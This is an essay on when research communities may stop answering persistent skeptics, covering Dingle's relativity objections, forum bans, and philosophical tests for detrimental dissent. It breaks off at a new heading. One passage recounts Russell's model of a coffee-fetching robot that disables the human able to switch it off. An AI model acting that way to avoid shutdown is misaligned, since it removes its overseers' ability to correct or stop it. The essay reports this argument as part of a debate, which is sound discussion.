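# When should research communities stop engaging persistent skeptics of their core claims?

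## What does it mean to stop engaging a skeptic?

Every research community has core claims, which most of its work takes for granted. Doctors who treat AIDS assume that HIV causes it, and many people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A few critics of such claims keep objecting for years after members of the community have replied. Continuing to answer them takes time and may drive other people away, but stopping risks losing someone who has noticed a real mistake. Philosophers of science, psychologists who study groups, and the people who run journals and online forums have all had to ask when stopping is reasonable.

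### An objection that came back

In September 1962 the British physicist and philosopher of science Herbert Dingle, a former president of the Royal Astronomical Society, told readers of *Nature* that Einstein's special theory of relativity appeared to contradict itself. He had published the objection two years earlier and repeated it in a book, but nobody had replied, even when he asked individuals to. Dingle (1962) wrote in *Special Theory of Relativity* that nothing could justify leaving "a twice-published criticism without a published refutation" if the criticism was wrong.

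The objection concerns two clocks, A and B, that move past each other at constant speed. According to relativity, an observer travelling with either clock finds that the other runs slow. Dingle chose a speed at which the moving clock runs at half the normal rate. By one of Einstein's equations, B reads 6 when A reads 12. By the companion equation, A reads 3 when B reads 6. Dingle concluded that A must read both 12 and 3 when B reads 6, which is impossible.

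The physicist Max Born, a Nobel laureate, replied in *Nature* in 1963. Lambare (2026), in *On Dingle's rebuttal of the special theory of relativity*, explains Dingle's mistake step by step. The two equations describe different events. The reading of 12 comes from a second clock, not from A. This second clock is at rest relative to A and synchronised with it, and B is passing it at the moment B reads 6. The reading of 3 comes from A, at the moment that an observer travelling with B would call simultaneous with B's reading of 6. The numbers conflict only if both observers agree on which distant events happen at the same time. In relativity they do not, so Dingle's proof of inconsistency depends on an assumption that contradicts the theory.

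Dingle did not accept this. In 1967 he restated his case in *Nature*, and the astronomer William McCrea answered him on the following pages. According to MathPages' *What Happened to Dingle?*, an unsympathetic account on a mathematics website, the journals printed many of his letters alongside refutations and then stopped accepting them. He wrote a book instead, *Science at the Crossroads* (1972), which complained that scientists had "ignored, evaded, suppressed" his proof. But *Nature* printed another round of replies to him in 1973.

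Dingle's earlier history complicates the case. He first attacked a different consequence of relativity, that a twin who travels at high speed and returns will be younger than the twin who stayed at home. He said the theory predicted no such thing, but correspondents persuaded him that it did, and he gave up the point before he began arguing about the clocks. Physicists who kept answering him in the 1960s had already seen him persuaded once.

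A persistent skeptic, as Dingle was by 1967, keeps rejecting a core claim after the community has answered the objections to its own satisfaction. Dissent is broader and includes any open objection to a conclusion that most of a group accepts. A student who questions a result once in a seminar is dissenting, but may accept the reply.

The words "to its own satisfaction" are there because a skeptic may think the answer misses the point. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the transcript of a public online exchange, contains an example. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes the risk from advanced AI seriously, replied with a formal model. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human may switch it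 off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and had earlier told a magazine that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms".

LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it relevant only if people clever enough to build a super-intelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. Russell's model is right about the robot it describes, but LeCun doubted that anyone would build that robot, and no calculation within the model can show whether they would. Dingle's mistake, by contrast, was in his own calculation, so anyone patient enough to check it could find it.

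### Doubts, standards and manners

People who complain about a difficult critic often fail to distinguish between doubting a core claim, criticising the community's standards, and being rude. One person may do all three, but each can occur without the others. In his 1962 letter, Dingle objects to relativity and also complains about how physicists treat objections. His objection fails, but his complaint that a published criticism deserves a published reply might still be fair.

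Some critics care mainly about standards. In 2025, the discussion forum LessWrong banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz described his quarrel with the moderators as a disagreement about "proper rules, norms, and practices" for a forum, rather than about a core claim.

Rudeness can accompany either kind of criticism, and defenders of a core claim can be rude too. In the 1930s Dingle attacked cosmologists whose theories he thought too speculative as "traitors" to science. The astronomer Willem de Sitter shared some of his worry but did not endorse the language. In the exchange over the coffee robot, Russell, who was defending the core claim, asked whether 2+2 had stopped being 4. Politeness is also a poor guide to how much trouble someone causes. Wikipedia's disruptive editing guideline, written by the site's volunteer editors, describes people who avoid personal attacks but still prevent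 others from reaching agreement, some of them while acting in good faith.

Warning a skeptic about tone doesn't answer their objection, so tone and objections need separate responses. Complaints like Achmiz's need a discussion of the rules, which is awkward for moderators to judge because they wrote the rules.

### From silence to a ban

To "stop engaging" a critic can mean anything from leaving one email unanswered to permanently closing their account. The steps below are ordered from mild to severe, and different people control each one.

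| Step | Who decides | What the critic still has |
|---|---|---|
| One person stops replying | That person, usually without saying so | The same venue and the rest of its readers |
| The community writes a standing answer and points to it | Whoever writes the answer, and each member who cites it in place of a fresh reply | The same venue, and a text to argue against |
| A venue limits posting or refuses papers | Editors or moderators | Other venues, and perhaps a smaller place in this one |
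| A venue bans the person | An administrator, a committee or the assembled members | Other venues only |

The first two steps are disengagement, in which people stop answering a critic who can still speak in the same venue. The last two are exclusion, which removes some or all of the critic's access to the venue. After disengagement, a newcomer can still read the objection and decide that it has merit, but exclusion makes that less likely.

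Individual silence is the most common step and the least deliberate. Scientific American's *Is how to engage with the crackpot at the scientific meeting* describes a conference talk in which a speaker presents a hopeless theory, one listener tries for ten minutes to show him the flaw, and the rest quietly leave. Each has a sound reason to go, since the time could go to research or to helping someone who will use the help. But together their choices produce a silence that nobody adopted as a policy. The essay raises the worry that scientists might also come to avoid colleagues whose odd ideas "actually have something to them". Silence is also hard for the critic to interpret. Between 1960 and 1962, Dingle could not tell whether physicists had found his objection trivial, had not read it, or had no answer.

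A standing answer removes that doubt, and the community has to write it only once. Relativity has a good one for the twin problem, which is now a standard exercise in introductory courses, and Lambare proposes setting Dingle's clock argument as homework. But a standing answer addresses only the objection it was written for. When Dingle dropped the twins and took up the clocks, physicists had to write a new one. A critic who changes the argument slightly each year can therefore force new replies indefinitely, and a tired reader may see little difference between that critic and one who has found a real gap in the standing answer.

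Editors and moderators control the next step, and they use it for many purposes besides ending arguments. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, now suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked text from an AI model. The suspension punishes carelessness, not opinions, but the procedure is still a useful comparison. According to the news summary site Particle.news, a moderator must document the problem, a section chair must confirm it, and the author may appeal. Few informal communities have as many checks when they decide to stop listening to someone.

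Bans differ most in who decides them. On LessWrong, the head administrator decides alone (Habryka, 2025, *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*). Wikipedia involves more people in the decision. Its guideline recommends that editors first correct the person courteously and ask for sources on the article's discussion page, then seek opinions from uninvolved editors. If the trouble continues, an administrator may warn the person or block the account, typically for 24 hours at first. A site ban requires either a consensus of editors or a ruling from the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel. Editors who take a case to the committee must argue from the person's conduct, not the content of articles.

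The guideline also includes a reply to critics who, like Dingle in 1972, take rejection as proof that nobody listened: "Do not confuse 'hearing' with 'agreeing with'." Wikipedia can be firm here because its editors report what reliable publications say rather than trying to discover whether a claim is true, so they can look outside their own group to learn whether a dispute has ended. Research communities write those publications, so when their members declare a question closed, they are usually relying on their own judgment of their own answer.

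### Slow, noisy feedback

People can rely on that judgment more safely when evidence arrives soon and clearly favours one side. Suppose a programmer insists that a colleague's code is broken. Someone can run a test and find out within a minute. If the programmer is right, the test will fail even if the team has thrown the programmer out, and the team will learn of its mistake.

Feedback on a claim is slow when the evidence arrives years later, and noisy when the evidence fits rival claims almost equally well. Feedback can have one defect without the other. Doctors who disagree about a treatment may wait five years for a trial result, but they can agree in advance on what to count, and a large randomized trial will usually distinguish a strong effect from none. A daily share price is available immediately but is poor evidence of whether a company's strategy is sound. Forecasts about the end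 of the century have both defects. Most of the people arguing about them now will not live to see the outcome, and much of what happens in the meantime fits several forecasts about equally well.

The exchange between LeCun and Russell is an example of noise. LeCun cited Facebook's decision, several years before, to stop maximising clicks as an example of how people can change a system's objective when problems appear. Russell said this supported his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. They agreed on the fact but drew opposite lessons from it, and neither lesson is unreasonable.

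Relativity is near the other extreme. Anyone can check the algebra in an afternoon, and at about the time of Dingle's book, physicists carried atomic clocks around the world and observed the kind of time differences he had called impossible. Dingle still never accepted that the theory was consistent. Quick, clear evidence does not always persuade the skeptic, but it lets everyone else judge the dispute without trusting either side.

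### Two errors

A community deciding whether to keep engaging a persistent skeptic can err by shutting out someone who is right or by keeping someone whose participation does more harm than good.

*Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point*, a Scientific American article by Matthew Nolan, then a doctoral candidate in neuroscience, gives the nutrition scientist John Yudkin as an example of the first mistake. In 1972 Yudkin published a book that blamed sugar, not fat, for rising obesity, and mainstream nutrition scientists marginalised him for the rest of his life. Nolan says Yudkin was right, since nutritionists now widely accept that sugar plays a central part. That reason doesn't fully support the verdict, because sugar could play a central part without fat being harmless. But even the view that sugar plays a central part took about forty years to become common.

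Nolan illustrates the harm that mistaken skeptics can do with South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki's government adopted the view that HIV does not cause AIDS. Experts later estimated that its policies led to more than 300,000 deaths. Those deaths came from a government acting on the skeptics' view, so they do not measure what scientists lose by continuing to engage a skeptic. Scientists usually lose the hours they spend on replies and the colleagues who leave. According to Wikipedia's guideline, productive editors may quit in frustration when disruption goes unchecked.

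Wrongly shutting someone out is the harder mistake to notice, partly because of how people form impressions. Denrell (2005) argues in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* that people tend to keep dealing with those they like and avoid those they don't. A good impression therefore leads to more contact, which can correct it, while a bad impression tends to last because it cuts contact off.

Suppose an editor reads three letters from each new correspondent and stops if all three are poor. A critic who writes a valuable letter half the time has a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of starting with three poor ones, in which case the editor will never see the good ones that follow. A second critic writes a valuable letter only one time in ten, but the first happens to be good. The editor reads on, and after a dozen letters has a fair idea of how often this critic's letters are valuable. The editor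 therefore discovers the lucky acceptance but not the unlucky rejection.

Denrell also finds that bad impressions change more easily when circumstances keep bringing people together anyway. Disengagement allows for this, since members who have stopped replying to a critic may still come across a good comment in the same journal or forum and reconsider. After exclusion, such as a ban, they would have to go looking for the critic's work. The article concerns impressions of individuals, so applying it to journals and forums is an analogy. A critic banned from one venue can also publish in another, and the ban hides less if enough members read both.

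Slow feedback makes the problem worse. Keeping a critic burdens particular people right away, and they can complain. If a community loses a correct critic, the remaining members share a mistake, and without an early test to reveal it, they may work for decades without meeting anything that looks like evidence against them. Known cases, such as Yudkin's, are those in which other people eventually reached a similar view, so a list of them will tend to understate how often communities lose correct critics. Some of the harm from keeping a critic also goes unrecorded, because moderators never hear from a newcomer who reads a hostile thread and decides not to post.

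## Which dissent do philosophers of science say may be set aside?

If communities rarely find out that they have lost a correct critic, the safest policy might be to keep listening to everyone. John Stuart Mill came close to recommending this in *On Liberty* (1859). Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, sets out Mill's reasons for hearing opponents. The ignored opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still "contain a portion of the truth" that nobody will notice without discussing it. And people who never have to defend their beliefs forget the reasons for them, so even true beliefs become "dead dogmas".

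Dingle's objection to relativity was wrong, but refuting it gave physicists some of the benefit Mill promised, because they had to spell out what the theory implies about simultaneity. A physicist gets most of that benefit from working out the answer once, so Mill's reasons for engaging with dissent are strongest when an objection is new and weaken each time the same person repeats it.

Some recent philosophers defend a duty to engage on narrower grounds. Quassim Cassam argues that people who cannot answer a challenge to a belief lose their justification for it, and so no longer know it. Jennifer Lackey thinks people sometimes have a duty to object to falsehoods so that bystanders do not accept them.

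Others deny that there is any general duty to engage with dissent. Jeremy Fantl points out that a person can know something and still be unable to find the flaw in a clever argument against it. Someone who listens with an open mind may lose confidence, and with it the knowledge. Fantl concludes that people should not engage open-mindedly with claims they know to be false. Robin McKenna argues against a general duty because engaging harms some people more than others. A woman of colour who tells her boss about sexual harassment may come to doubt what she knows if he dismisses her account, so McKenna thinks she cannot have a duty to argue with him.

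Aird adds that arguing with a skeptic may mislead people who are only listening. In one of his examples, Bob tells his colleagues over dinner that climate change is a hoax. Alex knows Bob is wrong and argues with him, but Bob has come prepared and appears to win. If the other guests resemble the general public, about 70 percent of them accepted climate change beforehand and about 15 percent were undecided. Some may now move towards Bob's view, and Aird thinks this would arguably be rational, since they have just watched Alex lose the argument.

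All of these arguments against engaging assume that the person who might reply already knows the truth. Alex can assume this because climate scientists have settled the matter independently of the dinner, but a research community can't when it is judging its own core claim. If its members are wrong, arguing with a closed mind will only protect their mistake. Fantl and McKenna give individual members good reasons to leave a reply to somebody else, but the community still has to decide whether anyone should reply.

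### Stubbornness on both sides

Karl Popper, best known for the view that scientists should try to refute their own hypotheses, wrote in a 1970 essay that science also needs some dogmatism, because scientists who give in too easily never discover how strong their theories are. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, built this idea into an account of how research works. In his account, the rules of a research programme tell scientists to protect a "hard core" of assumptions, much like the core claims of a community, and to adjust other assumptions when an observation does not fit. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) quotes his remark that rules of this kind save scientists "from becoming confused by the ocean of anomalies".

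Astronomy shows that keeping a theory despite conflicting observations can go well or badly. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, some astronomers searched for another planet. There wasn't one, and physicists could not explain the orbit until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers in the 1860s could not tell from their own stubbornness whether Mercury's case was like that of Uranus.

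The argument also supports skeptics who persist. If a critic drops an objection at the first confident reply, nobody will find out how strong the objection was. In a 1971 essay, Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a programme that is falling behind its rivals, provided that the scientist admits its poor record. But he also thought that journal editors could refuse such a scientist's papers and that foundations could refuse funding.

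Lakatos judged programmes by whether they predicted new facts or merely adjusted to known ones. That works for planets. Where feedback is slow and noisy, neither the community nor the skeptic may have much of a record of predictions to compare, and an editor who follows Lakatos's advice will be relying on an impression. (Modellers have tried to work out more exactly when stubborn members help a group, and when they or a propagandist mislead it.)

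### What critics owe in return

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, shifted the question from individual attitudes to how the community is organised. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she argued that criticism makes science objective only if a community follows four norms. Philosophers have since applied these norms to critics too.

| Norm | What the community must do | What the critic must do |
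|---|---|---|
| Public venues | Provide journals, conferences or forums for criticism | Publish the objection where others can examine it |
| Uptake | Respond with data, reasons or arguments, and change its beliefs where that is due | Respond to the replies, and give up points that others have refuted |
| Shared standards | Make public the standards by which it judges claims | Argue from standards that the community recognises |
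| Tempered equality of authority | Consider objections whatever the critic's status, while allowing for differences in ability and training | Make the same allowance for members who know more |

Longino's norms require a community to do more than permit dissent. She wrote that dissenting voices "must be cultivated". In the dispute over relativity, both sides failed to take up criticism. The physicists failed while they left Dingle's objection unanswered, and Dingle failed after they had answered it.

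Uptake therefore seems to provide a stopping rule, under which a community may move on once the critic no longer responds to what people say. But it is hard to tell when that has happened. Miller points out in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* that dissenters usually offer arguments, and that outsiders in particular struggle to judge whether those arguments are adequate or just repetitive. In their exchange over the coffee robot, Russell and LeCun could each have accused the other of a failure of uptake.

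In a comment published by Discover magazine, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt explained that scientists avoided arguments on blogs because critics kept raising issues that scientists had already discussed dozens of times. He proposed a test based on how often a scientist should have to correct a critic's misperception: "If they were sincerely looking for truth, the answer would be once." This test is too strict, though Schmidt's weariness is understandable. A sincere person can misunderstand a correct explanation, and the first explanation can fail to address the objection. Dingle eventually gave up his claim about the travelling twin, but it took more than one letter to persuade him.

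Schmidt also complained about the time that answering critics takes. A critic can write a list of ten objections in an hour, and answering each of them carefully may take an expert a day. If uptake means that the community must always respond, the critic controls how the experts spend their time. One proposal is therefore to add a fair division of this work to the uptake norm. For example, members who have already written an answer could ask the critic to say which step of it fails before anyone writes another. This gives some of the checking to the person who wants the discussion to continue, and someone with a real objection can usually do it.

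Rolin (2017) argues in *Scientific Community* that such responsibilities have a moral basis, because scientists show respect for other people as knowers when they answer criticism and give reasons for their claims. If so, a critic who treats every reply with contempt wrongs the people who wrote it, even if the criticism is correct. A community that ignores a critic for having no university post wrongs that critic in a similar way.

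Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, asks whether Longino's instruction to cultivate dissent would require scientists to cultivate Nazi race scientists. The usual answer is that it would not, because such people break Longino's norms by failing to take up criticism. Hicks thinks this misses what is objectionable about them, which is that they hold odious moral views, and that those views are enough reason to marginalise them.

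This would settle some cases quickly, but it is dangerous for a community that believes its core claim could help prevent a catastrophe, because its members may come to regard doubt itself as odious. Hicks is writing about racism and sexism, where the moral objection is to the scientists' values. A skeptic may share the community's wish to prevent the catastrophe and disagree about how likely it is.

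### Manufactured doubt

Many philosophers who want to identify bad dissent have been thinking about campaigns like that of the tobacco companies, which for decades paid for research that questioned the link between smoking and cancer. The companies benefited even without winning the argument, because governments were less likely to act while it seemed to continue. Biddle and Leuschner, who were concerned with similar efforts against climate science, call dissent "epistemically detrimental" when it hinders the growth of knowledge.

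They begin with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, which offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The offer looks wrong, but it is hard to say why. It rewarded only one conclusion, but on Lakatos's account scientists often set out to reach a particular conclusion and are right to do so. It had a political motive, but scientists also work for fame and money, and these motives can help science by spreading people across different lines of research. A scientist who cared only about politics or money, and not about the truth, would be a worse case, but it is extremely difficult to show this of any particular scientist, and some climate skeptics believe what they say.

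Biddle and Leuschner therefore stopped trying to judge motives and turned to inductive risk, the harm that follows from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid judgments about such harm. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company should want stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

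If everyone has to make such choices, it is harder to accuse anyone of bias. Research on bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, suggests a way to identify it. About 90 percent of government-funded studies of low doses linked the chemical to harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. Bisphenol A is thought to do harm because it resembles oestrogen, so those rats were unlikely to show any effect. Toxicologists had agreed not to choose animals this way. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt concluded that the studies were biased because they broke a standard that other researchers relied on, whatever the companies' reasons were.

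Biddle and Leuschner combine these ideas into four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental if all of them hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers, such as companies, at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

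They use "climate skeptics" to mean people who attack climate science, often as part of an organised campaign, and not climate scientists who doubt particular models. The severity condition is the easiest to apply. If people wrongly reject the hypothesis that human activity is warming the planet, there will be more floods, droughts and sea-level rise.

For the condition about standards, Biddle and Leuschner examine criticism of the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes that shows a sharp rise in temperatures during the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed in 2003 that the graph rested on bad data, but they had used an incorrect version of the data set. Mann's group had used a statistical method that summarises many data series as a few main patterns. In 2005 McIntyre and McKitrick argued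 that the graph's shape came from the way the group had centred its tree-ring data, and that it disappeared when they centred the data on a long-term average. But their rule for which patterns to keep had discarded the one that showed the warming, and researchers are supposed to make sure that whatever they discard is noise.

The remaining conditions concern who would be harmed by a mistake. If governments wrongly accept that humans are warming the planet, most of the harm will fall on industries that emit greenhouse gases, but if they wrongly reject it, the harm will fall mainly on people in poor countries and later generations. Research that makes the warming harder to detect protects the industries while exposing those people to harm. Biddle and Leuschner admit that the division is not this simple, because many people in rich countries benefit from cheap energy too.

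The case for violated standards is less clear-cut than they suggest. In 2006, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences supported the main finding, with high confidence for the previous 400 years and less for earlier centuries. But it agreed with the critics that the original centring method was not a good one, although the method made little difference to the result. Critics can therefore violate one standard while correctly pointing out that the other side has neglected another. A climate scientist who had stopped reading the critics in 2003 would have missed a sound statistical point, though little about the climate.

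### How dissent does its damage

None of the four conditions mentions harm to knowledge, so Biddle and Leuschner have to explain the connection. They contrast climate skepticism with dissent from Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, the claim Dingle's argument overlooked. Someone who rejects that claim today and ignores accepted standards is doing bad science. But no company stands to lose money if physicists are right, no politician will summon them to explain themselves, and their research will continue as before. Biddle and Leuschner would therefore not call this dissent detrimental.

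The hockey stick attracted much more attention. In 2003, a US senator used the first critical paper to oppose a climate bill. *The Wall Street Journal* took up the criticism in 2005, and a congressman, Joe Barton, then sent Mann and his colleagues letters demanding computer code, funding records and accounts of their work for the IPCC. He falsely implied that he could force them to comply. Mann hired lawyers and had less time for teaching and research.

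Scientists who expect attacks may also avoid a subject or state their conclusions too weakly, a kind of damage that is harder to measure. Several studies found that IPCC reports had underestimated emissions and sea-level rise, and some scientists told colleagues that they had held back for fear of attack. Biddle and Leuschner acknowledge that scientists may also underestimate out of ordinary caution, and that the effect of the attacks needs more research. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, a later paper that builds on their account, adds that such criticism can encourage intellectual vices in the people exposed to it. For instance, scientists who have spent years answering bad objections might become quick to assume that the next one is bad.

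Biddle and Leuschner call dissent detrimental because of what it does to a field, and they do not conclude that scientists should ignore it. They write that it is sometimes reasonable to ignore baseless objections, but that climate scientists ought to answer those that think tanks, newspapers and politicians have spread, both for society's sake and to protect their own reputations. On their account, then, a worthless objection needs no reply if it has no audience, but may need several once it has one.

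### Can anyone draw the line reliably?

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think it is a mistake to look for criteria for setting dissent aside. Their article *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) calls it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy. In their book *The Fight against Doubt* (2018), they find that each proposed criterion would exclude useful dissent or miss clear cases of harmful dissent. Furman points out in a review of the book that if scientists could dismiss any critic with a financial interest, they would also have to dismiss some defenders of the mainstream. Paul Offit, a leading advocate of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry, and a former head of the IPCC had investments in alternative energy.

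They object that the four conditions miss some of the clearest examples of harmful dissent. People who deny that childhood vaccines are safe, or that HIV causes AIDS, oppose the financial interests of drug companies, so their dissent does not protect producers at the public's expense. This does not contradict Biddle and Leuschner, who said only that dissent is detrimental if it meets all four conditions, not that all detrimental dissent meets them. But it makes the test less useful. The condition about standards is weak for a different reason, which is that opponents often agree on a rule but disagree about who has broken it, as when one group sees a signal in data that another group calls noise.

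Even a perfect test for bad dissent would not settle how scientists should respond to it. De Melo-Martín and Intemann do not see much promise in banning dissenters, rebutting them or trying to discredit them. They would rather address the reasons the public distrusts scientists, since a trusted community can tolerate a good deal of bad dissent. That is sensible advice for public health agencies, but it helps less when the problem is inside the community and a few members spend their free time replying to dissenters.

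Zamora Bonilla (2020), in another review of *The Fight Against Doubt*, replies that people rarely need strict criteria. They recognise many things by family resemblance, without a definition, and could judge dissent the same way. Most editors probably already work like this. But it is not much help if the person judging the dissent is already annoyed with the critic.

Other philosophers have tried to repair the test. Le Bihan and Amadi (2016), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, argue that severe consequences and hidden agendas only make harm more likely in some circumstances. They think skewed research reliably causes harm when it is effectively disseminated to the public. Their version covers vaccine skepticism because it doesn't require showing that the dissent favours an industry. It also explains why relativity cranks do little damage. But when a dissenter reaches a large audience,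 scientists still have to decide whether the research is skewed.

In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller (2021) keeps the concern with risk but drops the focus on producers. He considers dissent inappropriate if it fails any one of three requirements.

- **Political legitimacy.** The dissenting view must have come from a politically legitimate process, and so must any decision to act on it. Massive lobbying, for example, could make the process illegitimate.
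- **Fairness.** Acting on the view must not distribute the risk of error unjustly.
- **Workable standards of evidence.** The dissenters must not set the bar so high or so low that research cannot tell them anything, or choose a method knowing that it is likely to rule out an unwelcome result.

Miller illustrates the last requirement with a test of genetically modified corn on ladybirds. After eight days, almost all the insects that had eaten the corn were dead. In a second experiment, the researcher, a company employee, stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. Scientists can disagree within reasonable limits. Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Miller would allow 7 percent when testing whether a chemical is dangerous, but not 45 percent, which would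 make the test almost worthless.

The fairness requirement is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. Some people who denied that HIV causes AIDS said AIDS drugs were making patients ill, so each side could accuse the other of imposing unfair risks. In such cases, Miller would rely on the view more likely to be based on knowledge. He trusts a consensus more when its members mean the same things by their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence, and come from different backgrounds and institutions. If all these conditions hold, and something like money or personal investment best explains the dissent, he would side with the consensus.

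That is a good test for an outsider deciding whom to believe about AIDS. It rightly offers much less support to a small, young community whose members share a background and rely on one line of evidence. The argument from fairness also has a gap. An unjust distribution of risk shows that acting on a view without strong evidence would be wrong, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Miller answers that value judgments are bound up with scientific claims, so a flaw in one is a flaw in the other. But a community that fears losing a correct critic mainly needs to know how likely the critic is to be right. Miller accepts that targeting inappropriate dissent may be inadvisable.

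Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, treats each of the original four conditions as a matter of degree. Dissent need not satisfy them all, and the person judging it weighs them together. Vaccine skepticism can then count as seriously detrimental even though it does not protect an industry, and the verdict can change as the evidence changes. But somebody still has to decide how detrimental dissent must be before it can be set aside. The softer test also makes it easier to condemn a view that does badly on one condition and tolerably on the others.

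People have already used this kind of test well beyond industry campaigns. *Detrimental Dissent*, a column for the skeptics' organisation Centre for Inquiry Canada, discusses a *Philosophy of Science* article that applied four such conditions to people who doubt that academia is biased against women.

### The dispute over Lyme disease

*Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* (Elliott 2024) argues that criteria for setting dissent aside work in flagrant cases but fail in difficult ones. Its example is Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Doctors normally treat it with antibiotics for 10 to 28 days. Some patients still have symptoms such as fatigue afterwards, and a minority of doctors believe that the infection has survived and that months of antibiotics can help. Medical guidelines advise against this because long courses can have serious side effects and several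 randomised trials appeared to show no benefit. Prominent experts have called the dissenting view "antiscientific, baseless and unethical".

The trials are not quite as decisive as that suggests. Some found temporary improvements in fatigue. Some patients had already taken a lot of antibiotics, so they may have been less likely than others to benefit from more. Each trial tested one drug, while doctors who give long courses often combine several. The dissenters also point to reports of individual patients who recovered dramatically. Such reports are weak evidence, since some patients would have improved anyway, but doctors have to decide whether they count for anything. Elliott calls such decisions value judgments, meaning choices that no fixed rule settles.

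Elliott suggests managing the judgments rather than classifying the dissenters. A doctor can reject the minority view as a basis for ordinary treatment and still think it worth more research, or discuss it with a desperate patient for whom nothing else has worked. Public agencies can mention the disagreement while making clear where most experts stand. He cites the website of the US National Institutes of Health, which reported that the trials had shown no benefit but that some people challenged that interpretation. People on both sides can also meet. In 2016, Congress created a working group on tick-borne diseases with seven members from government agencies and seven from the public, including patients.

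This is the most practical of the proposals, and it makes the choice less stark. For example, scientists who do not accept a view can still fund a study of it. Elliott recognises that whoever chooses the members of a working group can influence its conclusions, and that mentioning a weak view can make it look stronger than it is. The approach also offers little help with a critic who has taken part in the meeting, read the trials and heard the value judgments explained, then returns the next month with the same complaint.

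### A sincere, unfunded, rude critic

Philosophers proposed most of these criteria in response to companies and think tanks. A small research community is more likely to face an individual critic. Suppose a group of seismologists warns that a large earthquake will probably strike their city within fifty years. For six years, a retired statistician has argued on their public forum that they have misread the record of past earthquakes. She believes what she writes, and nobody pays her. She also calls the seismologists frauds. They have answered her main objection twice and consider their answers sufficient.

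The skeptic meets three of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, as would anyone who doubted the earthquake warning, however honest or careful. If people wrongly dismiss the warning, many could die. Her demand for stronger evidence spares building owners the cost of strengthening their buildings but leaves tenants, who are mostly different people, at greater risk. Whether her dissent may be set aside therefore depends on the remaining condition, that she has violated established standards. If the dispute is about which of the old earthquakes to count, seismologists who judged her by their own standards would be deciding that question in their own favour.

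Le Bihan and Amadi would say that the harm the skeptic does depends on her audience. While only a few dozen people read the forum, she is unlikely to do much harm, even if her analysis is skewed. If a newspaper prints it, the same analysis could quickly become harmful. The seismologists could reasonably use the size of her audience to decide when to write a new public answer, but it would be odd to ban her because a journalist had noticed her.

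Under Miller's requirements, she has probably done nothing illegitimate, and her standard of evidence is workable if she can say what would change her mind. Whether she imposes an unfair risk depends on how likely the earthquake is, which is what she and the seismologists disagree about. Miller would then examine the seismologists' agreement. They have good grounds for relying on it if researchers from several countries reached it using different kinds of evidence, but not if all of them studied under the same professor and rely on the same trench. Personal investment won't settle the matter either, because both she, after six years, and the people who have built careers on the warning have plenty of it.

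Paetkau's scale would put her near the middle, and she might move up or down it as new evidence came in. Elliott's approach could start a better conversation, because the seismologists might discover that she roughly accepts their estimate but thinks owners should not have to pay until it is more certain. Another reply about old earthquakes would then waste everyone's time.

Longino's uptake norm fits the statistician's case best, because it concerns what people do over the course of an argument. If she has ignored both replies, the seismologists may stop writing new ones, but if the replies missed her point, they still owe her an answer. The two sides may well disagree about which has happened, so the seismologists could fairly ask her to identify the step in their reply that she rejects. If she could not, they could leave her posts up but unanswered, and the norm would not require them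 to close her account.

Her rudeness doesn't affect most of these verdicts. Rolin could say that the skeptic wrongs the seismologists by calling them frauds, but that would be equally true if her statistics were perfect. That wrong might justify asking her to stop the insults.

The remaining harms are the ones Biddle and Leuschner described, endless objections and a fear of speaking. They traced both to powerful institutions, but on a forum with forty members, one unpaid person can cause them. The statistician can take up a seismologist's free evenings, and her accusations may keep a student from posting a result. Her arguments don't show how often this happens, so the seismologists would have to count the hours they spend on her and ask the people who have gone quiet why they did.

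## Does dissent make groups more accurate?

Mill thought people gain something even from an opponent who is wrong. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested a version of this idea. They give small groups a problem with a best answer, arrange for some members to disagree, and count how many groups find the answer.

### Facts that only one person knows

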